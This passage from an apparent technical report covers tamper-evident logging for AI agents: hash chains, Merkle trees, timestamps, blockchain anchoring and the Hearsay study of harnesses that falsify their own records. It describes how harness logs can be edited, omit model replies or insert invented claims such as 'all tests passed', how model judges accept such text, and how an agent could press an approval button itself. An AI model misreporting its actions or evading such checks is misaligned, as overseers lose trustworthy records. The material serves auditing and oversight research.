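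A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a fixed-length fingerprint, or hash. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, require that the function be easy to compute and that it be practically impossible to find two different texts with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice for agent logs, produces a hash of 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash.

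In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the entry and the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H( h(i−1), entry i )

H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Suppose the last three entries of the kettle run form a small log. The fingerprints here are invented and have only four digits:

| i | Entry | Stored h(i) | h(i) recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
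| 1 | Tool call: `issue_refund`, order 8841, $64.00 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Tool result: `pending_approval`, edited to `approved` | 05ba | e93f |
| 3 | Final answer: $64.00 is on its way | d240 | 3a77 |

Anyone who recomputes the fingerprints will find that the second one no longer matches. If the employee also replaces 05ba with e93f, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because the harness computed d240 from 05ba. Removing an entry from the middle or swapping two entries also creates a mismatch.

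The check works only if every program converts an entry into exactly the same bytes. If two programs write the same record with its fields in a different order, the fingerprints will differ even though nobody has changed the record. Designs therefore prescribe a standard form. *halo-record*, an open-source recorder for agents, uses one for records in JSON, a common text format for data.

### An owner who rebuilds the chain

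Nothing in the formula is secret, so anyone who can write to the file can change an entry and recompute every fingerprint after it, which makes the chain valid again. At 48 microseconds per entry, the speed of one agent recorder, recomputing a million entries takes less than a minute. Removing entries from the end is even easier. If the employee deletes the last two entries, the remaining one is still a valid chain.

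Digital signatures solve part of this problem. Only the holder of a secret key can sign an entry, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who can write to the log but doesn't have the key can't forge entries. But the shop has the key, so it can still forge them, and an intruder who takes over the recording machine will probably get the key too.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, protect the entries written before such a takeover. An earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes how the machine authenticates entry j with a secret key A(j), calculates the next key as A(j+1) = H(A(j)), and destroys the old one. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who arrives after entry 499 finds the key for entry 500 but cannot forge anything earlier.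 A separate, trusted machine holds the first key and can derive all the others to check the log. A shortened log also fails the check, because a complete log ends with a closing entry and the intruder lacks the key to write one at an earlier position.

After the takeover, however, the intruder can make the machine write anything. The method also depends on the machine destroying its old keys. A shop that kept a copy of the first key could rewrite the whole log.

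Guarding against the log's owner requires someone else to hold part of the evidence. A checkpoint is a fingerprint of the whole log at one moment, given to another party, ideally with the number of entries. Suppose the shop sent its auditor the fingerprint d240 and the count 3 on the evening of the kettle run. It can no longer pass off the edited chain, which ends in 3a77, or the shortened one, which has one entry. The shop can still rewrite anything it has added since the last checkpoint, so more frequent checkpoints leave fewer entries open to change.

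### Outside timestamps

A timestamp adds a date that whoever keeps the log does not control. In Haber and Stornetta's design, the client sends a document's hash, not the document itself, to a time-stamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. RFC 3161, an internet specification, defines timestamp tokens of this kind.

To protect against a dishonest service as well, Haber and Stornetta included data from the previous client's request in each certificate. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert it among certificates that other clients already hold. The only remaining fraud is to prepare a false chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. The links do not depend on signatures, so they would still constrain the dates if somebody later broke the signature scheme.

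A timestamp shows that data existed by a certain time, but not when the event happened or whether the entry is true. If the shop invents an approval on Tuesday and dates it Monday, an honest timestamping service will still issue a valid stamp dated Tuesday. A customer who compares the two dates might become suspicious.

### Proving one entry among a million

With a plain chain, an auditor who holds only the latest checkpoint needs data for every later entry to confirm that an old one belongs to the log. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The full trace of the kettle run has eight entries, from which the shop can build a small tree:

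1. Hash each of the eight entries.
2. Join the eight hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which gives four.
3. Do the same with those four, which gives two.
4. Hash the last two together to get a single hash, the root.

The root depends on all eight entries and can serve as the checkpoint. Suppose the auditor has the root and wants to verify entry 7, the tool result with `pending_approval`. The shop supplies the entry and three hashes, one for entry 8, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entries 1 to 4 together. The auditor hashes entry 7, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and compares the final value with the root. The other seven entries can remain private.

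Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 640 bytes.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compared a classic chain with the authors' tree on a log of 80 million events. The chain might need 800 MB to prove that a randomly chosen event is in the log, while the tree needed 3 KB. Their prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core.

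Their tree can also show that a log has only grown between two checkpoints. The log's owner supplies enough hashes for the auditor to rebuild both the old root and the new one from a single tree. If the owner has changed an old entry since the first checkpoint, no set of hashes will produce both roots.

These proofs expose tampering only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an owner who knows that nobody will audit an entry can change it without being caught. An owner could also show one version of the log to a regulator and another to a customer. Each version would pass an audit on its own, so auditors need to compare the checkpoints they have received or get them all from one public place.

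Public logs of website certificates apply these ideas on a large scale. A browser uses a certificate to check which key belongs to a website. Certificate Transparency publishes certificates in append-only Merkle trees, where a site's owner can look for any obtained without permission. Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees as Crosby and Wallach describe them (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*).

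### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a chain, Merkle trees and a public blockchain in a recorder for agents. The prototype is about 1,500 lines of Python and intercepts the agent's tool calls. Each event has eight fields, which might look like this for the kettle refund:

| Field | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model proposed `issue_refund`, order 8841, $64.00 |
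| Policy evaluation | Rule "approval above $50", version 3: escalate |
| Human approval | None |
| Execution | The exact request that went to the payment system |
| Effects | Status `pending_approval` |
| Context provenance | Hash of the order record the agent had read; production system |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent software and the refund tool |
| Delegation provenance | Empty, because no other agent requested the refund |

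An auditor could use these fields to check the $50 rule. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning because it varies between providers, raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and may be off-limits for customers to log under the provider's contract. Like TraceAegis, the recorder would also miss the mistaken message to the customer, unless the agent sent it through a tool.

The recorder chains the events and groups them into epochs of, for example, 100. It builds a Merkle tree for each epoch t and combines the tree's root M(t) with the previous epoch's result:

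R(t) = H( M(t), R(t−1) )

It then sends R(t) to a small program on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain and no single party can easily rewrite. The ledger stores the 32-byte R(t), a pointer to the previous root, the sender's identity and the time, but nothing from the events. If somebody deletes a whole epoch, the next epoch's pointer no longer leads to an available root.

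The researchers measured the computing charge for 100 such transactions on a test network and projected the prices from assumed fees. These are their figures for 100,000 events, at one event per second:

| Events per epoch | Time between anchors | Cost on a low-fee network built on Ethereum | Cost on Ethereum itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
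| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The shop's agent is less busy. With 1,000 runs a day and two tool calls per run, it takes 72 minutes on average to fill an epoch of 100, and an intruder could rewrite events during that time. Anchoring once a minute instead would cost the shop about $3.30 a day on the low-fee network.

Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an ordinary log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in 100 took around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder signs a blockchain transaction at the end of each epoch. These delays are negligible next to a tool call that takes a second. Most measurements used synthetic events, with a check on 38 real events from five coding runs.

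To test detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions:

| Change | Chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed only edits and deletions of the last event, which has no successor to reveal the break.

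The first three rows apply to an attacker who changes events but does not recompute the fingerprints. An owner who rebuilds the chain could hide every edit from a check of the chain, and could also rebuild Merkle trees stored on the same machine. Only the roots on the blockchain help against that owner, and they protect an event only after its epoch has been anchored.

The structured fields also made the log easier to search, a benefit that requires no cryptography. In a staged incident, a text search of the ordinary log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the policy field returned just the relevant one.

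### What a blockchain adds to a timestamp

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five ways of anchoring a log, from no anchor to a blockchain. They argue that only the blockchain works for two parties who have not agreed beforehand on whom to trust. Suppose the shop's agent orders kettles from a supplier's agent, and the companies later disagree about who authorised the purchase. If the shop had anchored its log with a timestamp service, the supplier might not accept that service as neutral, whereas both companies can read a public blockchain.

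A blockchain can also expose competing versions of a log. A timestamp service will stamp any fingerprint, so the shop could have two versions of its log stamped every evening and later produce whichever suited it. Agent Flight Recorder accepts only one root per epoch number from a given recorder and treats a later, conflicting root as evidence of misconduct. A transparency log, or an auditor who receives and keeps every checkpoint, can do the same without a blockchain.

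Even with a blockchain, the supplier has to know in advance which blockchain program and sender identity belong to the shop's recorder. Otherwise the shop could run two recorders and reveal only one. The supplier also needs the events themselves, which remain in the shop's storage. If the shop loses them, the blockchain shows only that some log existed.

The researchers did not test their system against a timestamp service, but they acknowledge that one, or a transparency log, may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) also proposes a blockchain but accepts that these alternatives may offer similar properties under different trust assumptions. Brömme adds that transactions from several agents may reach a blockchain in a different order from the actions they record, so the log needs its own sequence numbers.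 For a shop with a known auditor, it should be enough to use a timestamp service and have the auditor keep the checkpoints. The case for a blockchain is strongest in disputes between organisations that have not agreed on an auditor.

### Three other designs

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a gateway that logs and timestamps its decisions about an agent's tool calls. All the calls pass through the gateway, which checks them against a signed, machine-readable mandate. The shop's mandate could allow refunds of up to $50 automatically and require a person to confirm larger ones. The gateway adds each decision to a hash chain and periodically gets a timestamp for the Merkle root of a batch. Racioppi plans to use qualified timestamps, which come from providers recognised under EU law and carry a legal presumption of integrity. If a manager later approves an action that the gateway blocked,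 the gateway appends the approval and leaves the old entry unchanged. The system is still being built, so Racioppi gives targets for its speed and coverage but no results yet.

In a hospital's log, an unusually long entry may show that a patient had a scan, even if nobody can read its content. To prevent this, Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, gives every entry the same number of hashes, usually 8 to 12, plus a signature. At 256 bits each, the hashes take up 256 to 384 bytes whatever the event. Creating an entry took about 28 microseconds in a test on synthetic data.

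Kao proves that nobody without the signing key can produce valid evidence for an event the system never signed. The proof does not cover an owner who has the key, so this design still needs outside checkpoints. Kao suggests individually anchoring high-stakes events, such as assigning a patient to a group in a clinical trial, and anchoring routine events in batches, which costs 10 to 100 times less.

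halo-record is the simplest of the three to adopt. A developer adds one line of code, and the package writes each action to a chained file that anyone can verify without a key. Its checkpoint is the number of records and the latest hash, which a "witness" stores. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, reports that its developer, Brian Kuan, intends to fund the project by running a witness service. A witness run by the shop itself would not convince the shop's customers. The project describes the witness as a check on completeness, but a witness can only reveal the loss of records it has already counted, and an action that the recorder never wrote down leaves nothing to count.

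### Write-once storage

Checkpoints reveal a deletion but do not restore the deleted entries. Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires hardware such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

Write-once storage (WORM, for "write once, read many") would stop the shop's employee from replacing `pending_approval`. But many products enforce the write-once rule in software on ordinary disks, so an insider with full privileges and physical access may be able to bypass it. In their conference slides, Crosby and Wallach object that the security of such appliances depends on their working correctly. A customer can test a checkpoint but would have to trust the shop that the storage works.

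The two methods work well together because the storage preserves the entries and the checkpoint lets an outsider confirm that they are the originals. For a company's internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient.

### Erasing personal data

A customer may ask the shop to delete her data, and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, often gives her the right to this. If her messages are in the chained entries, deleting them breaks the chain. If those entries are on write-once storage, the shop cannot delete them at all. It therefore has to separate the content from the log before it writes the first entry:

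1. Store the message in an ordinary database, together with a long random number called a salt.
2. Put only the fingerprint H(salt, message) in the log.
3. To prove to an auditor what the message was, supply the message and the salt so that the auditor can recompute the fingerprint.
4. To erase the message, delete it and the salt, including any backups, and add a log entry recording the deletion.

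The chain remains valid because it never contained the message. The salt prevents anyone from recovering the message by guessing. If the log contained only the hash of the amount "64.00", anyone could hash every amount from $0.01 to $999.99 and find the match in at most about 100,000 attempts, which takes a computer less than a second. Guessing becomes infeasible if the amount is hashed with a random 128-bit salt that the shop has since destroyed. A customer number left in plain text elsewhere in the entry would still identify the customer.

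*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another Internet-Draft by the AEBA proposal's author, includes a similar mechanism. A "tombstone" record replaces the deleted content and preserves the chain, and a fingerprint taken before deletion can later confirm what the content was. The draft's definition of this fingerprint does not call for a salt, so someone might recover short or predictable content by guessing it and checking each guess against the fingerprint.

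Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the content, and the operator erases it by destroying the key. The recorder derives each event's key from an epoch key, and each epoch key from a master secret. This lets the shop show an auditor three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest, but it complicates erasure. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that destroying an event's key does not erase the event while the epoch key can recreate that key. The master secret can also recreate the epoch key, so the shop would have to replace the master secret too and re-encrypt everything it wanted to keep. A separate random key for each customer would be easier to destroy.

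Organisations also delete old records in bulk, for example when a retention period ends. Crosby and Wallach's tree can store attributes of the events, which lets the owner delete an agreed class of old events and prove that no others are missing.

### Logging the judge and the baseline

The shop's monitoring produces records that also need protection. Without it, the shop could rerun a judge until it passed the kettle run and keep only the last verdict. Or it could widen a baseline after an incident and claim that the run had looked normal at the time. The log should therefore contain at least these details:

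| Event | What to log |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict | Hash of the trace the judge read; the judge's exact version, prompt, rubric and settings; its raw reply and the verdict |
| New baseline | Hash of the baseline and of the list of runs behind it; alarm thresholds; versions of the agent's model and harness; who approved it |
| Baseline alarm | Version of the baseline; measured drift and threshold; hash of the run; what a person decided and why |

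Each repeated verdict should be a new entry so that the earlier one remains visible. Sharif's draft requires every record to include the agent's software version but makes the language model's name optional. The shop should require both, because a baseline applies to one combination of model and harness.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a tamper-evident record for alarms that halt an agent. The monitoring system supplies a hash of the baseline, the measured drift, the time, the cause and a hash of the trace. A named person adds a decision, such as resuming the agent or recalibrating the baseline, and signs the evidence and the decision together. The system cannot forge the decision without that person's key, and any later change to the evidence invalidates the signature.

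Brömme proposes hashing and anchoring monitoring reports as a separate stream of evidence, with the same kind of checkpoints as the agent's own log. Checkpoint timing matters most for baselines. The shop should anchor the hash of a new baseline before using that baseline on any live run, because a timestamp from after an incident cannot show that the baseline was in place beforehand.

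## Whether a sealed log can be believed: the Hearsay experiment

A sealed log, one protected by a hash chain or signatures, exposes later edits but not entries that the harness falsified or left out in the first place. If the shop's harness had recorded the kettle refund as `approved` at 14:02:13, the log would still pass every integrity check.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness falsify its own record, asked models and people to spot alterations, and then compared harnesses' records with an independent record of the same runs. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct is not proof of that conduct.

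### What harnesses keep and what they lose

Dai and colleagues first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including the coding agents Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. They found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but the harness itself wrote it. One of these logs had a checksum, which the harness also calculated.

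A language model read the frameworks' source code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A second model, from another vendor, reached the same verdict on 15 frameworks and gave partial credit on the sixteenth. People checked a sample of 33 of the first model's findings, which did not include this one, and agreed with 26, just under the 80% that the researchers had required in advance. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

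The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made aider falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never written, stating that all the tests now passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs. This was predictable from how a hash chain works, so the runs are more useful as test material for other ways of detecting falsification.

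Harnesses also lose log entries without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per model reply. If a reply contains more than one, SWE-agent rejects it, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Of the records from 28 runs of the unmodified harness with GPT-5.5, 19 lacked at least one tool call that the model had made. In total, 37 of the 412 calls were missing. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of them because the reply contained more than one call and 14 because they contained an argument it doesn't accept. The researchers could not explain the other two.

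A refused call does no damage, but an auditor may still need to know about it, for example if the refund agent tried to issue three refunds for one kettle.

Among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers counted 33 as misleading, 31 of them from SWE-agent. SWE-agent produced 15 in 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 and 4 with Claude Sonnet 5, so an operator who changes only the model may get a less complete log.

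A crash can also remove entries without breaking a chain. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that allows or refuses each tool call and adds its decision to a hash chain in a database. To save time, a database can confirm an entry before writing it to disk. With that setting, crashes in five runs lost seven decisions that the service had already sent out, but every chain still passed verification.

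The service's normal setting avoids this by writing each decision to disk before returning it. If the write fails, the service returns no decision. Shaw tested this setting in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes and full disks. Across about 156,000 requests, every decision the service returned was in the chain. On a laptop, it could handle about 58 decisions a second for one customer organisation, which is ample for a shop whose agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day.

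However, the chain also contained 287 decisions for requests that got no answer and 4,548 that reached the agent after the two-second deadline. An auditor who finds a recorded approval still needs other evidence that the refund went out.

### What readers notice

Even if the seal can't establish that a record is true, a careful reader might be able to. To test this, Dai and colleagues had five coding harnesses attempt 14 programming tasks twice each, using Claude Sonnet 5. Three models then read the record of each run, along with two files that the harness had not written, the output of the failing test before the run and the code changes at the end. The models had to name the software fault that the agent had worked on.

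In a separate test, the models had to say whether somebody had altered a record. The researchers copied 115 records and changed one entry in each copy by removing it, rewriting it or adding one. They refined their method until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the copy side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. These were therefore careful forgeries, and clumsier ones would be easier to spot. People did smaller versions of the first test and all of the second:

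| Reader | Named the fault | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% |

The readers understood the runs well, although the scores in the first column depend on the grading. Those scores use the majority verdict of three grader models, and Claude would have scored 72% with the strictest grader alone. The harness's record helped, but Claude named the fault in 64% of runs when it had only the two outside files.

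None of the readers would be much use for screening. Gemini caught most of the altered records, but it also flagged two in five of the clean ones. Claude had the fewest false alarms, but if one record in 100 were altered, only about 9% of the records it flagged would be altered, and it would miss half of the altered records.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. Dai and colleagues gave Claude and DeepSeek the falsified aider records and asked directly whether each was a faithful account. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged more of the honest records (11 of 14) than of the incomplete ones (8 of 14).

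Claude noticed the invented paragraph in all 14 records when asked this question. The paragraph described a test run, but the record contained no output from one. When the researchers asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the paragraph as the agent's report every time. A model judge scoring an agent's work may therefore accept a statement it would have doubted if the rubric had asked about the record itself.

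The models also overestimated their evidence. For every answer, they had to quote passages and say whether each was corroborated, meaning that it came from something other than the agent's own words. A program then checked who had written each passage:

| Reader | Called corroborated by the reader | Corroborated according to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 48% |
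| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 41% |

Even the right-hand column is generous, because it includes tool results recorded by the harness. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from the two files that the harness had not written. So when a judge such as Sauron cites evidence for a verdict, the reviewer needs to know who wrote the cited entry. The models are poor at labelling entries with their authors, so the shop could have a program do it for every cited entry.

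### Comparing two records

Dai and colleagues' remedy is an independent record. A harness has to call the model, and it has to start programs and change files to get anything done. The researchers recorded both from outside the harness. A proxy stored every request to the model and every reply, and a monitor logged each process that started and each file that changed. A program then compares the two records in both directions:

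1. It splits the harness's record and the model traffic into units, such as one message, one set of tool arguments or one tool result.
2. It looks for each unit of the model traffic in the harness's record. If a unit is missing there, the harness omitted it.
3. It looks for each unit of the harness's record in the model traffic. If a unit has no match, the harness invented or rewrote it.
4. It disregards a short list of entries that a harness legitimately writes without sending them to the model.

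Suppose an employee changes the shop's harness so that it logs `approved` whenever the payment system returns `pending_approval`. The comparison for the kettle run would look like this:

| Model traffic, from the proxy | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks for `issue_refund`, $64.00 | Model asks for `issue_refund`, $64.00 | Match |
| Tool result: `pending_approval` | – | Omitted by the harness |
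| – | Tool result: `approved` | Invented or rewritten |
| Final answer: $64.00 is on its way | Final answer: $64.00 is on its way | Match |

The proxy has the real status because the harness had to send it to the model.

The comparison found all 28 of the falsified aider records. Dai and colleagues then altered records from four sets of runs:

| Runs | Altered records found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
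|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, five harnesses | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with exemptions added later |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The first test was the easiest because the program could compare each altered record with the original. In the other tests, it received one record at a time, as an auditor would.

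The DeepSeek test gives weaker evidence about false alarms. With the exemptions the researchers had set beforehand, the program flagged 37 clean records. Most of these contained a last tool result that the harness had never sent back to the model, so nothing in the model traffic matched it. The researchers had anticipated this for one harness. After seeing the records, they extended the exemption to two others, which reduced the false alarms to one.

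The researchers fixed every rule and exemption for the GPT-5.5 runs before the first record existed, so the 64 of 66 and the 0 of 84 are the fairest results. The program also flagged all 199 clean records from the DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 runs when they paired each one with the independent record of a different run, so it had not simply become too lenient.

In an adversarial test, a model that knew the rules found one gap in them, which the researchers then closed.

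A team that builds its own harness can expect a first round of false alarms like the 37, until it works out which entries to exempt. Some may remain even then, because zero false alarms in 140 clean records is still consistent with a true rate as high as 2%, or about 20 false alarms a day at 1,000 runs a day.

Staff would also have to handle alerts about real but innocent differences. In 15 of the 84 clean records, the program correctly reported tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. In six records from another harness, cline, it reported long file contents that cline stores in shortened form.

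The overhead is modest. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The independent record took up 2.8 times as much space as the records it checked, mostly because some harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

### What the independent record misses

One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 runs changed a failed test to a passed one in a run's last tool result. Because the harness never sent that result to the model, the proxy had no copy. The process monitor logs only a program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and not the text of its output.

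A harness can also give the model false data. If the shop's harness changed `pending_approval` to `approved` before passing it on, the proxy would store the false status too, and the two records would match. Dai and colleagues tried this with a harness that turned failing test results into passing ones. The false result entered the model traffic in 11 runs, and the exit codes exposed it in all 11, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. A process monitor at the shop would not help in the same way, because the refund happens on another company's computers. The shop would have to compare its record with the payment system's log.

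The harder case is an operator who controls both records and can make them agree. Outside timestamps limit later changes, but an operator could falsify both records before stamping them. The model provider may have another copy of the calls. For the three-harness GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy was identical to the proxy's. For the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

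These copies contain only the model traffic, so no outsider confirms the log of processes and files. If a company runs an open model on its own servers, no outsider has a copy of the model traffic either. Its second record is then useful mainly for catching faults and dishonest employees who control only one of the two records.

The experiment covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, run by a single operator. Agents that work for days, or mostly through other companies' services, may be harder to check.

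### Estimating what no record contains

Two records can both miss the same action. If every action passes through one trusted gateway, the gateway can number each one, and a missing number reveals a lost entry. Without such a counter, an auditor can use the overlap between incomplete logs to estimate how many actions all of them missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

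Suppose the shop's harness log contains 900 actions and its gateway log 800, with 720 in both, so the harness log has 90% of the actions in the gateway log. If the logs lose entries independently, the harness log should also have 90% of all actions, which puts the total at about 900 / 0.9, or 1,000. Together the logs contain 980 different actions, so about 20 are in neither.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested a version of this on replayed agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the software that collected the logs. It compared the logs with the final state of the system, such as changed database records and sent messages. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of faults in the test. If those runs count as failures, the result no longer establishes Theodoro's target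 success rate of 90%.

Without the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because one outage often removed entries from both logs. In simulations, the method also failed when actions that left no trace in the final state were a fifth more likely to go missing from the logs. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, though it was hardly wider than before. An auditor could not have detected the problem from the result alone, and would have to know how the logging worked and which failures could affect several logs at once.

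### From records to claims

An auditor usually has to decide whether an operator's claim about its agent is true, and even a good log may lack the evidence for that. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, uses the term "Decision Evidence Gap" for the difference between having an audit record and being able to answer a concrete question about a decision.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, propose a way to close it. A claim is auditable if somebody specifies four things before anyone looks at the records:

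1. the policy, including its version;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the records needed, who writes each one, and whether the auditor can obtain them;
4. the rule for reaching a verdict.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish a violation. It is supported if they establish that every relevant action was captured and complied with the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

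The example is a fictional law-related firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says that "a person approves every external email", but doesn't specify the period, what counts as approval or where anyone could check it. The auditable version covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. A signed-in person must have approved a grant before each email was sent. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and contains the attachment's fingerprint, and it may cover several documents for the same recipient. This version is narrower than the firm's statement because it does not cover emails without attachments.

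Three systems write the records. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs every delivery. Zhao and colleagues work through five states of the evidence:

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and allows email to any address | March claim undecidable |
| B | For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server logged a person's approval three seconds before the agent's entry | This email complied |
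| C | For another, the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window and the gateway logged the delivery, but the complete grant log has no matching grant | This email violated the policy; March claim contradicted |
| D | For a third, the agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email undecidable |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four from the same account | Fourth email undecidable |

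In state A, the configuration shows what should happen to an email but not what did happen. The evidence in state B establishes what happened to one email. To support the whole claim, the auditor would need a complete gateway log for March and a match like this for every delivery by the agent.

The chat confirmation in state C is not enough, because the agent's own interface wrote it and the policy requires a grant from the server. The person may well have meant to approve the email, but the policy was still broken. This verdict depends on the grant log being complete. If somebody could have approved a grant for this email during the hour lost in state D, state C would be undecidable as well.

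In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email outside its logged path, its software may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway could settle the question in future by recording which program sent each message.

A single violation contradicts the claim, but a missing log can make it impossible to prove the violation. An operator could therefore benefit from losing that log. Zhao and colleagues recommend that auditors report a lost log as a failing, separately from the verdict. They made up the records to teach the method and have not yet tested how often auditors who use it reach the right verdict.

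### Why a sealed log cannot support the claim alone

The sealed log in state E is an instance of a general limit, which Zhao and colleagues prove by comparing two possible histories:

1. In the first history, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants, so the claim is true. In the second, it also sends c without a grant, and its software leaves c out of the log, so the claim is false.
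2. The log contains a and b in both histories. Its entries, fingerprints, signatures and checkpoints can therefore be identical.
3. An auditor who reads only this log has to reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

An auditor could use a gateway log to tell the two histories apart, because c would appear in the log only in the second. If the grant log is complete and has no grant for c, the auditor can then call the claim contradicted.

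The proof applies only if the agent's side could have left out an action and none of the independent records that the auditor reads would have captured it. If every email must pass through a gateway that the agent's side doesn't control, the second condition is false and the claim can be supported.

Zhao and colleagues' model also makes assumptions about the people and systems that write the records:

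- The agent's side may omit actions but never records one that it did not take.
- Independent systems accurately record what passes through them, and the agent's side cannot alter their records.
- An approval logged under a person's account came from that person.
- A complete log contains every event of its kind in the period.

The first assumption is doubtful, since Dai and colleagues easily made a harness fabricate a message. The proof holds without it, because a harness that can falsify entries only adds more histories that fit the same log. The verdict in state C does depend on it, because only the agent's own log shows that the agent, rather than a person, sent the email. The gateway shows only that the email left the account.

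The third assumption may fail if an agent can operate a browser where its user is signed in. The agent could then press the approval button itself, and the server would log an approval that nobody gave. Even a real approval does not show that the person understood the email.

The same argument applies to approvals. If only the agent's side records them, the records could look identical even if nobody had approved anything. The approval therefore has to come from a separate system and include the details that matter, such as the recipient or the amount.

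Routing actions through such a system doesn't have to slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues cite a firewall that checked each tool call against a policy and kept signed, chained records, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Its records can support a claim only if the agent can't bypass the firewall.

The online shop could claim that no refund above $50 left its account in March unless a supervisor had already approved that order and amount. The card processor's ledger would list the refunds, and a separate approval system would list the approvals. The kettle run does not contradict this claim, because the $64 never left the account.

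The run does contradict another claim, that the shop pays every refund within five days of its agent announcing it. The customer has the message promising the refund, and the processor's complete ledger contains no payment. An auditor could therefore find the claim false without opening the harness's log.

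## What regulators and courts require of the record

The kettle's owner can prove her case only if the processor's ledger still exists when somebody asks for it. Record-keeping laws determine which records survive until a dispute, and rules of evidence govern how a court may use them. The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to keep logs, but it covers fewer agents and requires less of their logs than some sellers of audit software suggest.

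### Which agents the AI Act covers

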